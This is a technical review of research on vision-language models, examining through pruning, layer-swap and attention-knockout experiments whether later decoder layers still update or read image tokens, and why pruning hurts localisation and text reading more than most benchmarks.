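Ghosh and colleagues tested updating and reading in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered questions about images from BLINK, a visual perception benchmark, and captioned the same images.

They began by measuring how the collection of image states changes from layer to layer. One measure is matrix entropy. From the states at one layer, they compute a matrix of inner products and scale its eigenvalues λᵢ so that they add up to one. The entropy is

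S = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ

and exp(S) is the effective rank, or roughly how many directions the states spread over. If the states spread equally over ten directions, for example, the effective rank is ten. A second measure, intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how many directions are needed to describe the variation among nearby states. The third, trajectory curvature, is the average angle between the change a layer makes to a token and the change the previous layer made to it.

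For image tokens, all three measures settled after a brief adjustment in the early layers, while for text tokens they kept changing throughout the decoder. This alone is weak evidence for the updating claim. If a layer rotated all the image states together, the entropy would stay the same even though every state had changed. Constant curvature means only that successive changes keep turning by a similar angle, and those changes can still be large.

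Ghosh and colleagues' swap between layers is stronger evidence because it changes the model's internal states directly. They combined image states from one layer with text states from a later layer, ran the remaining layers, and compared the output with the unmodified model's. For captions, they measured the cosine similarity of the two texts' sentence embeddings. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the similarity stayed near 1.0 however far apart the two layers were. When they took the text states from the earlier layer instead, the similarity fell steadily as the gap grew. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B showed the same pattern, as did the question-answering tests.

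This supports the updating claim, but with limits. Before the swap at layer b, the text positions had already attended to the normally updated image states, so the experiment only shows that the layers after b could do without those updates. If b is late, the caption might also stay the same because the remaining layers hardly attend to the image positions at all. Swapping in states from a different image would help separate these explanations, since a changed caption would mean that the late layers still use the image. The similarity score may also miss small errors, because a caption that mentions two dogs and one that mentions three can have very similar embeddings.

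### Longer answers depend on the image for longer

Ghosh and colleagues then removed all the image tokens after a given layer, varying that layer across the depth of the decoder. They compared three kinds of output: a single-token answer to a multiple-choice question, an answer that had to give both the option's index and its text, and a caption.

Removing all image tokens at earlier layers gradually lowered accuracy on single-token answers. Accuracy fell much more when answers had to match both index and text. Captions changed sharply when the tokens were removed early, and came close to the unpruned model's only when the tokens stayed until the later part of the decoder. As the tokens were kept for more layers, LLaVA's captions recovered the most and InternVL's the least.

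Some of this difference comes from the scoring. A model can guess a multiple-choice option, which limits how far its accuracy can fall, while a single wrong word makes an exact match fail. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that strict scoring is partly why the longer answers are more sensitive. So the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of output length, although there is good reason to expect one.

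Suppose a model with 32 layers writes a 100-token caption. The first 99 generated tokens each pass through every layer, which gives the model 99 × 32 = 3,168 chances to attend to the image beyond those it had while processing the prompt. Deleting the visual tokens after layer 24 removes the 792 chances in the last eight layers. A one-token answer has none of these additional chances, because it is complete before any generated token passes through the decoder.

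These extra opportunities can matter because the model can't determine in advance everything that a caption will mention. A question about the colour of a man's shirt specifies which visual detail is needed during prompt processing, but "Describe this image" specifies very little. The model needs to identify what the man is holding only once the caption has reached "a man in a yellow shirt holding". It can get this information from the image positions if the question positions haven't stored it.

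In a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, *VisiPruner* kept the image throughout prompt processing and removed it only while the model generated the answer. Accuracy on GQA, where answers are usually a single word, fell from 62.0 to 61.7. The score on MM-Vet, where answers are longer, fell from 31.2 to 26.1. Generated tokens therefore do use the image again when answers are long, but the model keeps more than four-fifths of its MM-Vet score when they can't.

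They also removed the image from only some of the layers during generation. Removing it from layers 26 to 32 left the MM-Vet score almost unchanged at 31.1. Removing it from layers 9 to 15 lowered the score to 28.3 in the paper's main results and 29.2 in its appendix. In this model, generated tokens seem to get most of their useful image information in the middle layers. A long answer can thus depend heavily on the image even when the last few layers have no access to it. This doesn't contradict the caption results, since a caption can differ from the original without being worse, and Ghosh and colleagues tested other models and removed the image at many depths.

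Step-by-step reasoning might make a model more dependent on visual tokens if longer outputs give it more chances to use the image. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on M3CoT, a set of questions about images that require multi-step reasoning. The models either answered directly with one token or first wrote a summary, a caption and a chain of reasoning. When the researchers removed the image tokens after an early layer, direct answers were more accurate than answers that followed a reasoning chain.

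The caption within the chain deteriorated most, followed by the reasoning and then the summary. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that early layers already encode the coarse information a summary needs. Alternatively, the model may be able to write much of the summary from the question alone. Worse reasoning didn't always lead to a wrong final answer.

One explanation for the weaker performance of reasoning chains is that the model needs the image repeatedly. Errors in the text could also contribute. If the model writes a wrong caption, later steps have to work from it, even if they wouldn't have needed the image themselves. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give the model a correct caption and then remove the visual tokens while it finishes the chain.

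### What a model can learn to do without

All the results so far come from models whose own weights stayed fixed. If researchers retrain a model without late image tokens, it can learn to move visual information into the text positions earlier. Its performance then shows what the architecture can do, which may differ from what the original model was doing.

The complete *HiDrop* method is one example. Its version of LLaVA-1.5-7B receives the visual tokens only at layer 9 of 32, removes most of them in stages between layers 10 and 18, and removes the rest at layer 25. After full retraining, it uses 88.9 per cent fewer visual tokens on average and keeps 98.3 per cent of the original's performance across eleven benchmarks. A smaller version with 2.7 billion parameters uses a later window, from layer 15 to layer 28 of 32.

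They also retrained the 7B model with different exit layers, without the staged deletion. For exits between layers 22 and 28, average performance ranged from 98.4 to 100 per cent of the original and didn't rise consistently with depth, so the differences may be mostly noise from training. With an exit at layer 22, the model scored 61.9 on GQA, the same as the original. In a more extreme experiment, *HiDrop* reduced the visual tokens from 576 to one over the middle layers, and the retrained model kept 99.6 per cent of its GQA performance. Because that model was retrained, the result doesn't show that the original needs only one token at that depth.

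Ghosh and colleagues tested how much of the damage from removing image tokens a model could repair with LoRA, a lighter form of retraining that trains a small set of added weights. They removed the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B after various layers and fine-tuned each version to reproduce the full model's outputs. The models captioned Flickr8k photographs and answered questions about charts from ChartQA, with no answer options to choose from.

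With fine-tuning, captions recovered substantially at most removal depths and almost completely when the tokens were removed late. The fine-tuned models' outputs also varied less across methods of choosing the next token. On ChartQA, fine-tuning helped much less, and models that lost the image tokens in the shallow layers never fully recovered. Ghosh and colleagues think that early removal destroys precise visual detail that fine-tuning can't rebuild. They think scoring also contributes, because a chart answer with one wrong digit gets no credit, while a caption with one wrong word can still be very similar to the original.

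## Why does pruning spare most benchmarks but damage localisation and text reading?

Pruning does little harm on benchmarks whose questions a model can answer from part of the image. Scores fall much further on localisation (marking where an object is) and on reading text in photographs, because these tasks usually depend on detail from one particular place. But much of that drop comes from how pruning methods choose and number the tokens they keep, so the later layers need the image less than the drop suggests.

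### One pruning setting, very different losses

Endo and colleagues applied FastV to a model that combines a SigLIP image encoder, a small connecting network and Llama 2 7B, a language model with 32 layers. They deleted visual tokens after layer 3 and tested the model on twelve benchmarks. Four of these test localisation, in which the model receives a phrase such as "the man in the yellow shirt" and must output the coordinates of a box around him. The box usually counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

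These are the scores on eleven of the benchmarks with 75 per cent of the visual tokens deleted (the twelfth, TallyQA, tests counting):

| Benchmark | What it tests | No pruning | 75% deleted | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSR | True-or-false statements about spatial relations | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0.1% |
| AI2D | Questions about diagrams | 54.3 | 52.4 | 3.5% |
| POPE | Whether an object is in the image | 87.4 | 83.2 | 4.8% |
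| VizWiz | General questions | 59.3 | 56.3 | 5.1% |
| GQA | Objects and how they relate | 63.3 | 58.4 | 7.7% |
| VQAv2 | General questions | 78.9 | 72.7 | 7.9% |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 54.9 | 31.8 | 42.0% |
| OCID-Ref | Localisation in cluttered scenes | 40.7 | 5.7 | 86.0% |
| RefCOCO | Localisation from short phrases | 60.9 | 6.7 | 88.9% |
| RefCOCO+ | Localisation by appearance | 55.0 | 6.1 | 88.9% |
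| RefCOCOg | Localisation from longer phrases | 56.3 | 5.1 | 91.0% |

Localisation scores fell in a roughly straight line towards zero as the pruning ratio rose. Deleting half the tokens reduced the average localisation score by 45 per cent. Scores on most of the other benchmarks hardly changed until very few tokens were left.

The TextVQA loss is larger than in several earlier papers, partly because those papers' prompts included a list of words that a separate text-recognition program had found in the image. The answer may therefore have been in the prompt's text before the language model processed any of the image. Endo and colleagues left the list out, so the model had to read the words from the image.

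The tiny loss on VSR is less impressive than it looks. Guessing on true-or-false statements gives about 50 per cent, and the unpruned model scored 63.3, so its score could fall only about 13 points before reaching chance.

A pruned model can fail at localisation or reading because the method kept the wrong tokens, because it disturbed the positions of the tokens it kept, or because the later layers needed information that only the deleted tokens held. The first two are faults in the pruning method, so only the third would be evidence about what the later layers do.

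### The ranking keeps the bottom of the image

When FastV deleted 75 per cent of the tokens after layer 3, the surviving tokens were on average 80.7 per cent of the way down the image. That average would be 50 per cent for an even sample and 87.5 per cent for the bottom quarter alone. FastV therefore came close to cropping the image to its lowest part, regardless of the question.

Endo and colleagues trace this to rotary position encoding, the method by which Llama 2 represents the order of tokens. Before the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, it rotates each pair of their coordinates by an angle proportional to the position. The attention score, before the softmax, is then proportional to

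Σₖ rₖ cos(φₖ + (m − n)θₖ)

where rₖ and φₖ depend on the contents of the query and the key, and θₖ is the fixed rotation speed of coordinate pair k. If the query and key are similar, the angles φₖ are small, and the terms add up when the two positions are close together. As the distance m − n grows, the pairs rotate out of step and their terms partly cancel. Attention therefore tends to fall with distance even if the content stays the same.

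A bias towards nearby tokens is useful for text, where nearby words are often the relevant ones, but it distorts the ranking of image patches. The image enters the sequence row by row from the top, and the question follows it, so the bottom row is closest to the question. In LLaVA-1.5's grid of 24 by 24 patches, a patch in the top row is 552 positions further from the question than the patch at the bottom of the same column. FastV ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the last text token, so its ranking is biased against patches near the top. The bias was weaker when Endo and colleagues ranked the tokens at layers 8, 16 and 24. They suggest that shallow layers attend more to nearby positions, as other researchers have found in text-only models.

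To check this explanation, they left the rotation out of the ranking scores and kept it everywhere else in the model. They also tried ignoring attention altogether and keeping evenly spaced patches:

| Tokens kept after layer 3 | Average localisation | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.2 | 54.9 | 63.3 |
| Highest attention (FastV) | 5.9 | 31.8 | 58.4 |
| Highest attention, without rotation | 16.7 | 41.6 | 61.2 |
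| Evenly spaced | 28.0 | 41.4 | 61.8 |
| Attention without rotation, plus some evenly spaced | 27.2 | 46.6 | 62.3 |

Keeping evenly spaced tokens scored almost five times as high as FastV on localisation, although both methods deleted about three-quarters of the tokens at the same layer. Choosing different tokens recovered nearly half of the 47.3 points that FastV lost. The combined method, which kept slightly more tokens than the others, did best on TextVQA. Even spacing covers the whole picture but leaves fewer tokens for each object and word, so some tokens have to come from the region the question is about.

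The size of the failure also depends on the image encoder. When Endo and colleagues added a second encoder, DINOv2, FastV's average localisation score after the same pruning was 27.2. The loss of nearly 90 per cent therefore applies to one model, although the ranking problem appeared in both.

### Deleting the same tokens before the language model

GQA and POPE scores hold up surprisingly well if FastV keeps mostly the bottom of the image. One explanation is that information from the top of the image moves during the first three layers to positions that FastV keeps. Another is that the model can answer many of the questions using only the remaining patches.

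Endo and colleagues ran a control to distinguish between the two explanations. They recorded which tokens FastV kept for each question, then reran the model with the others deleted before they reached the language model. The deleted tokens therefore couldn't pass information to the remaining ones in layers 1 to 3. Scores on every benchmark fell little or not at all compared with normal FastV, so this early transfer can't be what keeps them high.

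They also report localisation scores for the ranking without rotation. The average score was 16.7 when they deleted three-quarters of the tokens after layer 3, and 17.7 when they deleted the same tokens before the language model. With tokens chosen at layer 8, the corresponding scores were 27.3 and 28.3. Access to the whole image for eight layers helped the experimenters choose which tokens to keep, but gave the model no other measurable advantage in locating objects.

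For this model, the control is evidence against the anchor-token hypothesis of Chen and colleagues, which holds that early layers gather the needed image information. But it doesn't rule out that the image encoder compensates for pruning, since the patches have already exchanged information there.

Chen and colleagues' own results seem to point the other way. These are their scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B with tokens deleted before the language model (K = 0) or after layer 2 (K = 2):

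| Setting | Nocaps | Flickr30K | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0, R = 50% | 100.9 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 34.3 |
| K = 2, R = 50% | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 |
| K = 0, R = 75% | 27.2 | 61.4 | 72.8 | 35.1 |
| K = 2, R = 75% | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 |
| K = 0, R = 90% | 7.0 | 53.2 | 66.8 | 34.7 |
| K = 2, R = 90% | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 |

At a pruning ratio of 75 per cent, waiting until after layer 2 raises the Nocaps score from 27.2 to 94.6. Both the delay and the choice of tokens could contribute to this gain, because FastV deletes tokens at random when K is 0 and ranks them by attention when K is 2. The gain therefore does not establish that two layers are enough to move most of what a caption needs into the text positions. Random deletion after layer 2 at the same ratio would separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues tested it only at 50 per cent, where it barely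 lowered the score.

The Nocaps collapse is also hard to explain by missing visual information alone. On Flickr30K, another captioning benchmark, the gap at 75 per cent is only 2.2 points, and at 90 per cent deleting tokens before the language model gives the better score. Something specific to the Nocaps runs, such as a change in the form of the captions, may have contributed. Endo and colleagues did not test captioning, so their control does not show whether early transfer matters for captions.

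### Questions that need little visual detail

When Endo and colleagues removed the whole image, the model did much worse on most of the twelve benchmarks, though VizWiz and AI2D were exceptions. The model therefore needs the image for most of these benchmarks, but a small part of it is often enough. Comparing scores with and without an image can't show whether a benchmark requires fine detail.

Newer models show the same tolerance. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted random image tokens before they reached the language model and tested the models on POPE. With 75 per cent of the tokens deleted, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B fell by only about 3 per cent. The accuracy of two larger models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B, didn't fall steadily as more tokens were deleted, and was slightly higher with a quarter of them deleted than with none.

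The encoder may already have spread information between patches, so Lan and colleagues also altered the images themselves. They took POPE questions that asked whether an object was present, chose cases where it was, and blacked out the object's pixels. This lowered the rate of "yes" answers only from 97 to 87 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 96 to 90 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B. A black shape can still reveal an object's outline, so they then covered the whole box around the object, which lowered the rates to 71 per cent for LLaVA and 74 per cent for Qwen.

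In a harder test, they used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one. The correct answer was then "no", but LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" 63 per cent of the time and Qwen3-VL-4B 27 per cent of the time. The rest of the scene seems to support a "yes". A baseball field makes a glove likely even when none is visible, and almost any sample of patches will show that the scene is a baseball field.

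Accuracy can also hide a loss of evidence. For each question, Lan and colleagues measured the margin

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

and found that it shrank when they removed or replaced the object, although it often stayed above zero. The model gives the same answer until the margin changes sign. A pruned model's unchanged accuracy is therefore compatible with weaker visual support for many of its answers.

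Even benchmarks of spatial questions can require little information about location. Endo and colleagues shuffled the position encodings of the image tokens, so the language model received every patch but with the wrong location. Average localisation fell from 53.2 to 8.0. GQA fell only from 63.3 to 60.3, and VSR, which is entirely about spatial relations, from 63.3 to 59.2. A benchmark on which a model scores about as well without correct patch locations is a poor test of whether pruning preserves spatial information.

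### When the remaining tokens lose their positions

Localisation depends so heavily on position that pruning can ruin it even when it removes very few tokens. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing 1 per cent of MiniGPT-v2's visual tokens lowers its RefCOCO score from 87.35 to 18.58, but its GQA score only from 59.6 to 58.77. MiniGPT-v2 uses 256 tokens per image, so 1 per cent is two or three patches, too few for their absence to explain a drop of almost 69 points.

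The damage comes from how the remaining tokens are numbered. Many methods delete tokens before the language model, which then numbers the remaining ones from the start. If the first two of five tokens are deleted, the third receives the number that belonged to the first. Some methods also leave the remaining tokens sorted by importance score, so neighbouring patches no longer have neighbouring numbers. Rotary encoding turns these numbers into angles, so the language model processes the image as if its patches had been rearranged. Chien and colleagues introduced both errors into LLaVA without removing any tokens. Each error alone substantially lowered the RefCOCO score but hardly affected GQA.

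Restoring the original numbers recovers much of the loss. The table gives RefCOCO scores with half the visual tokens deleted before the language model:

| Model | No pruning | New numbers | Original numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.14 | 15.34 | 51.42 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 87.58 | 56.35 | 75.50 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 85.96 | 49.16 | 73.48 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 88.69 | 2.73 | 68.91 |
| Shikra | 87.65 | 9.40 | 49.33 |

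For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the misnumbering accounts for 36 of the 41 points lost. Shikra recovers less when the numbering is corrected, so which tokens are deleted, or how many, must matter more for Shikra. When Chien and colleagues deleted random tokens from Shikra and kept the original numbers, it scored 79.01, compared with 49.33 when tokens were ranked by importance.

The language model relies on these numbers partly because the image encoder provides little other information about location. Chien and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a patch's position from its state in LLaVA's encoder. Its accuracy was 98.37 per cent at layer 1 but only 2.61 per cent at layer 23, whose output LLaVA uses. The position could still be present in a form the probe can't detect, but the damage from renumbering suggests the language model can't recover it well either.

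Misnumbering doesn't explain the FastV results of Endo and colleagues, because their version kept the original numbers. A comparison by Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Nüwa*, helps to separate the two faults. They reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B to an average of 128 visual tokens with several methods and measured how much of its performance remained:

| Method | Ten question-answering benchmarks | RefCOCO benchmarks |
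|---|---|---|
| FastV | 85.0% | 18.6% |
| SparseVLM | 93.4% | 12.8% |
| VisionZip | 97.6% | 8.1% |
| Nüwa | 97.9% | 75.2% |

The three existing methods rank in the opposite order on localisation and question answering. VisionZip, which selects and merges tokens before they reach the language model, appears to lose almost no performance on question answering but is the worst of the three at locating objects. Simply averaging neighbouring tokens onto a coarser grid scored 23.01 on the RefCOCO test set, compared with 10.34 for FastV, 4.49 for VisionZip and 58.30 for the unpruned model.

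Huang and colleagues then changed only the position numbers of the surviving tokens, spreading them over the original range. VisionZip improved from 4.49 to 21.39 because it had compressed its position numbers into a short range. FastV improved only from 10.34 to 13.41 because it had kept the original numbers, and its main fault was its choice of tokens.

The Nüwa method divides the image into regions, keeps important tokens from each, and merges nearby tokens into some of the kept ones. It prunes again in the middle of the language model, using similarity to the question. In an ablation, selecting tokens by region raised the RefCOCO score from 6.83 to 43.50 and lowered the GQA score from 58.84 to 57.94. The regions improve both coverage and numbering, so this experiment can't separate their effects, but it does show that question-answering scores barely reflect poor localisation.

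### Tokens that matter only later

The damage also depends on the layer at which a method ranks the tokens. Endo and colleagues used FastV's original ranking to delete 75 per cent of the tokens after layer 3, 8, 16 or 24. Pruning after layer 3 or 8 badly damaged localisation, while pruning after layer 16 or 24 barely lowered scores, even on localisation. At those two later layers, the surviving tokens clustered around the object that the phrase described.

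Either the better ranking or the later deletion could explain this. In *SwiftVLM*, Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied only the ranking. They ran unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B and recorded, for each layer, the 20 per cent of visual tokens that received the most attention from the last text token. They then reran the model with each layer's selection, always deleting the other 80 per cent after layer 2. They used 1,000 examples from each of six datasets, three of them for localisation. Selections from around layer 15 worked best. Those from shallow layers gave uneven results, and those from deeper layers brought no further improvement.

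Early rankings go wrong because the model hasn't yet processed the question enough to identify which image tokens are relevant. In one TextVQA example, Qian and colleagues found that some tokens in the bottom half of the ranking at layers 1 to 9 were in the top tenth at layers 10 to 20. This is only one example, but the selection experiment suggests that early rankings often miss important tokens. In another example, FastV and a method called PyramidDrop both deleted the patch containing the name "NASRI" before it was needed, and the model answered incorrectly.

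SwiftVLM tries to avoid such losses by setting low-ranked tokens aside. It works as follows:

1. After layer 3, it keeps the highest-ranked tokens and groups the others by similarity.
2. It replaces each group with one averaged token, which continues through the next layers.
3. At the next pruning layer, it brings back the individual tokens and adds to each one the change that its group's averaged token has undergone.
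4. It ranks all the tokens again, so a token with a low rank at layer 3 can still survive.

The method prunes at layers 3, 11 and 15. To see which parts of the design helped, Qian and colleagues started from PyramidDrop, which deletes tokens in several stages, and made one change after another. The RefCOCO scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, combined with their result for the standard PyramidDrop, were:

| Method | 192 tokens | 128 tokens |
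|---|---|---|
| No pruning (576 tokens) | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| PyramidDrop | 22.2 | 3.0 |
| With corrected positions | 42.6 | 23.2 |
| Also pruning at better layers | 64.5 | 42.8 |
| Also merging low-ranked tokens | 63.7 | 51.9 |
| Also bringing them back for re-ranking | 66.6 | 55.2 |

With a budget of 192 tokens, PyramidDrop lost 53.7 points. Correcting the positions recovered 20.4 of them, and pruning at better layers recovered another 21.9. Merging and re-ranking together added 2.1, which left a gap of 9.3. The exact shares might depend on the order of these changes, but faulty positions and poor selection clearly caused most of the loss. With 128 tokens, the remaining gap was 20.7 points. The average RefCOCO object covers about 102 visual tokens, so this budget leaves few spare tokens to cover the object's surroundings or make up for mistakes.

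Reading text depends less on position than localisation does. In the same study, VisionZip at 128 tokens scored 44.4 on TextVQA, close to the unpruned model's 46.9, but only 4.6 on RefCOCO. FastV scored 39.7 on TextVQA and 12.8 on RefCOCO. To read a name, the model mainly needs the patches that contain the letters, and often doesn't need to know where in the picture they were. FastV's losses on TextVQA therefore more plausibly come from deleting those patches. When SwiftVLM retained 22.2 per cent of the tokens in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which uses more detailed images, the model's score fell from 65.5 to 62.4 on TextVQA and from 85.3 to 79.6 on RefCOCO.

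The re-ranking result is also relevant to the updating claim, though it concerns the middle layers. A token set aside after layer 3 skips several layers and then receives the same correction as every other token in its group. If the model depended on updating each image position individually in those layers, such tokens should be of little use when they return. They are still useful, which suggests that a shared, approximate update is often enough.

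### What localisation still needs after the middle of the decoder

Endo and colleagues combined their findings in a method called FEATHER. After layer 8, it keeps tokens selected by attention without rotation, plus some evenly spaced tokens. After layer 16, it prunes much harder, using attention alone. In the strongest setting, only 3.3 per cent of the visual tokens remain in the second half of the decoder. FEATHER's average localisation score is then 39.3, 26 per cent below the unpruned model's 53.2. FastV's score is 5.9 with a similar saving in computation.

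This supports a limited form of the late-layer claim. If 3.3 per cent of the image tokens preserve three-quarters of the localisation score, the second half of the decoder doesn't need most of the image positions, even for a task that requires precise visual detail. The 26 per cent loss may also overstate what layers 17 to 32 needed, because some of it could come from the earlier pruning after layer 8.

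The claim is limited because FEATHER keeps the tokens most likely to matter, and the later layers could still be reading an object's edges from them. The later layers could do the same with the tokens left after pruning 75 per cent at layer 24. None of these experiments tested removing all the visual tokens, and the LISA result doesn't show what would happen if they were removed, because LISA's language model doesn't draw the outlines itself.

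Huang and colleagues provide the strongest sign that localisation does need late access to the image. Using attention knockout, they blocked one kind of connection at a time in each quarter of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers. "Last position" means the position from which the model predicts the next token, and the unmodified model scores 58.30 on RefCOCO:

| Layers blocked | Image to image | Other text positions to image | Last position to image |
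|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 18.17 | 54.75 | 57.85 |
| 9–16 | 2.64 | 14.11 | 2.01 |
| 17–24 | 19.27 | 15.94 | 64.52 |
| 25–32 | 19.31 | 15.08 | 59.10 |

After layer 16, the last position no longer needs to attend to the image. But blocking the other text positions from attending to it in layers 25 to 32 lowers the RefCOCO score to 15.08, while GQA only falls from 61.9 to 61.12. Taken at face value, the RefCOCO result contradicts the reading claim for localisation. Blocking attention among the image positions in the same layers lowers RefCOCO to 19.31, which would contradict the updating claim as well. Huang and colleagues conclude that localisation needs text positions to keep extracting visual information, whereas most question answering relies on what they extract in the early and middle layers.

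These results are compatible with the success of late pruning, because the few tokens it keeps may be the ones that text positions still have to read. But they are puzzling in another way. If the last position doesn't need the image after layer 16, any location information that other text positions read in layers 25 to 32 has to pass from them to the last position within those same layers. Blocking hundreds of connections also shifts attention weight elsewhere and may disturb the states in general. Such a disturbance could affect box coordinates more than a one-word answer, even if no needed information is missing.

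An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by comparing two interventions after layer 24. The first would block attention to every patch except those in and around the target object, and the second would block attention only to the patches on the object. If late layers need to read the object's location, the second should do much more harm, even though it blocks far fewer connections.

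## What can be inferred when deleting tokens changes little?

Deleting visual tokens is an intervention, so a small loss of accuracy shows that the model could reach that score on that task without the deleted states, given what remained. Most problems with the argument from pruning come from forgetting the last condition.

### The loss that each claim needs

Let A be a model's accuracy on a benchmark with every token in place, and A(S, K) its accuracy when an experimenter deletes the set of visual tokens S after layer K. The loss is

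L(S, K) = A − A(S, K)

In FastV's best-known result, Chen and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked half of the visual tokens (S) after layer 2 (K = 2) and found a performance loss close to zero.

Testing the reading claim requires a different loss. Let I be the set of all image tokens, and suppose the late layers of a 32-layer model start at layer 22. If the claim is true, L(I, 21) should be about zero. FastV's loss can't be used instead, because FastV deletes tokens much earlier, which makes the test harsher, but also deletes fewer of them, which makes it milder.

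An experimenter can test the updating claim without deleting tokens by holding the image states fixed at their layer-21 values while text positions continue to attend to them. If the claim is correct, little should change. Testing the use claim requires an experiment that changes what the late layers do at text positions.

### Two tokens with the same fact

Suppose that two visual tokens, a and b, each contain the fact that the man's shirt is yellow. Either is enough for the model to answer correctly, nothing else in the input gives the colour away, and no text position has read it yet. On questions about the shirt, the losses are then:

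- L({a}, K) = 0
- L({b}, K) = 0
- L({a, b}, K) = 100 points, if the model never guesses correctly

If two image tokens carry the same fact, someone who deleted one token at a time would conclude that neither mattered. If ten tokens carried it, an experimenter could delete nine of them, a pruning ratio of 90 per cent, without losing the fact. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses this problem under its philosophical name, overdetermination. When several causes are each sufficient for an effect, removing any one of them changes nothing, so experiments that remove one cause at a time systematically miss them.

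Visual tokens largely duplicate one another. Song, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*, compared two ways of choosing 64 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens. One keeps the tokens that receive the most attention in the image encoder, and the other keeps a varied set related to the question. The two sets scored 52.1 and 51.7 on TextVQA, although they shared only about 26 tokens. *Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) prunes on the basis of duplication, keeping tokens that differ from a few reference tokens, and reports comparable performance with 88.9 per cent of the visual tokens deleted.

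Some tokens carry little information, rather than information that other tokens duplicate. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found that about 30 per cent of an image's tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B form one cluster of near-identical vectors. The cluster's centre hardly changes between images, so these tokens can't contain much about any particular picture. Deleting clusters that the researchers call "dead" raised the average score on twelve benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

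Deleting an empty token never removes information, but deleting a duplicate does if no other copy remains. Low attention doesn't reliably identify the empty tokens. Yang, Cao and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Intermediate States*, found that tokens with low attention can contain recognisable visual cues and contribute significantly to the image's overall information. The clusters may also be specific to older encoders, because *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found none like them in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL.

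### Five questions in a hundred

Suppose that 95 of a benchmark's 100 questions need only the gist of the picture and five need fine detail. A deletion that destroys all the detail lowers accuracy by at most 5 points, and often by less. If the model used to answer three of the five correctly and now guesses one correctly, accuracy falls by 2 points, which looks like a small loss in exchange for a faster model.

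Averages also hide changes that cancel out. If b is the share of questions that go from right to wrong after a deletion, and c the share that go from wrong to right, then

L = b − c

A one-point drop in accuracy could mean that one answer in a hundred went from right to wrong, or that ten did and nine went from wrong to right. Song and colleagues show how many such differences a small gap in scores can hide, although they compared two pruned versions of a model rather than a pruned version with the original. The two versions scored 58.7 and 56.0 on GQA, a gap of 2.7 points, but on 13.4 per cent of the questions one was right and the other wrong. Only the better version was right on 8.1 per cent of the questions, and only the worse version on 5.3 per cent. Two runs of the weaker method with different small changes to the images differed on only 2.4 per cent, so chance variation explains little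 of the disagreement.

Many benchmark questions seem to need only the gist of the image. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) compared pruning methods with shrinking the image. Shrinking did better across general benchmarks, and at 99 per cent compression it still scored 51.6 per cent on MMBench, while FastV fell to about 24 per cent.

The benchmark's effect is clearest when the deletion stays the same. In *Attend, Transform, or Silence*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed every visual token from LLaVA-1.5-7B after layer 16 of 32, as Lin and colleagues had done. They also tested *ShortV* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which keeps all the visual tokens but freezes them in chosen layers, here 20 of the 32. A frozen token passes through a layer unchanged, but text positions can still attend to it.

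| Benchmark | Form of answer | All tokens, all layers | All removed after layer 16 | Frozen in 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Yes or no | 1866.15 | 1852.02 | 1831.26 |
| POPE | Yes or no | 85.94 | 86.89 | 86.19 |
| MMBench | Choice of options | 64.18 | 63.92 | 64.60 |
| MMMU | Mostly choice of options | 36.11 | 35.67 | 35.67 |
| ScienceQA | Choice of options | 69.46 | 69.71 | 68.27 |
| AI2D | Choice of options | 55.18 | 55.38 | 54.24 |
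| GQA | Free | 61.94 | 54.77 | 60.49 |
| TextVQA | Free | 58.21 | 52.17 | 53.63 |
| VizWiz | Free | 54.09 | 49.68 | 49.65 |
| OCRBench | Free | 31.50 | 5.20 | 28.10 |

Removing the tokens barely changes scores on the six benchmarks with fixed answers but lowers them on all four with free-form answers. The score on OCRBench, which tests text reading, falls by 26.3 points. Lin and colleagues had reported almost no loss from this removal, but their main comparison used only the six benchmarks with fixed answers. Yuan and colleagues also found that removal lowered the score on VQAv2, which has free-form answers, from 76.5 to 66.3, while the score on the multiple-choice SEED-Bench went from 66.1 to 66.2.

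It isn't clear why the form of the answer matters so much. When the prompt lists the options, text positions may be able to collect evidence about each one before layer 16. Free answers can also be several tokens long, and each new token could normally attend to the image again. The first six rows alone would suggest that layers 17 to 32 never need to attend to the image, but the other four rows are evidence against that.

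### When other components compensate

A component can matter in the intact model even if removing it changes little, because other components can compensate. The best-known evidence comes from text-only language models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer as a result, and some feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. When the layer whose output was replaced was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

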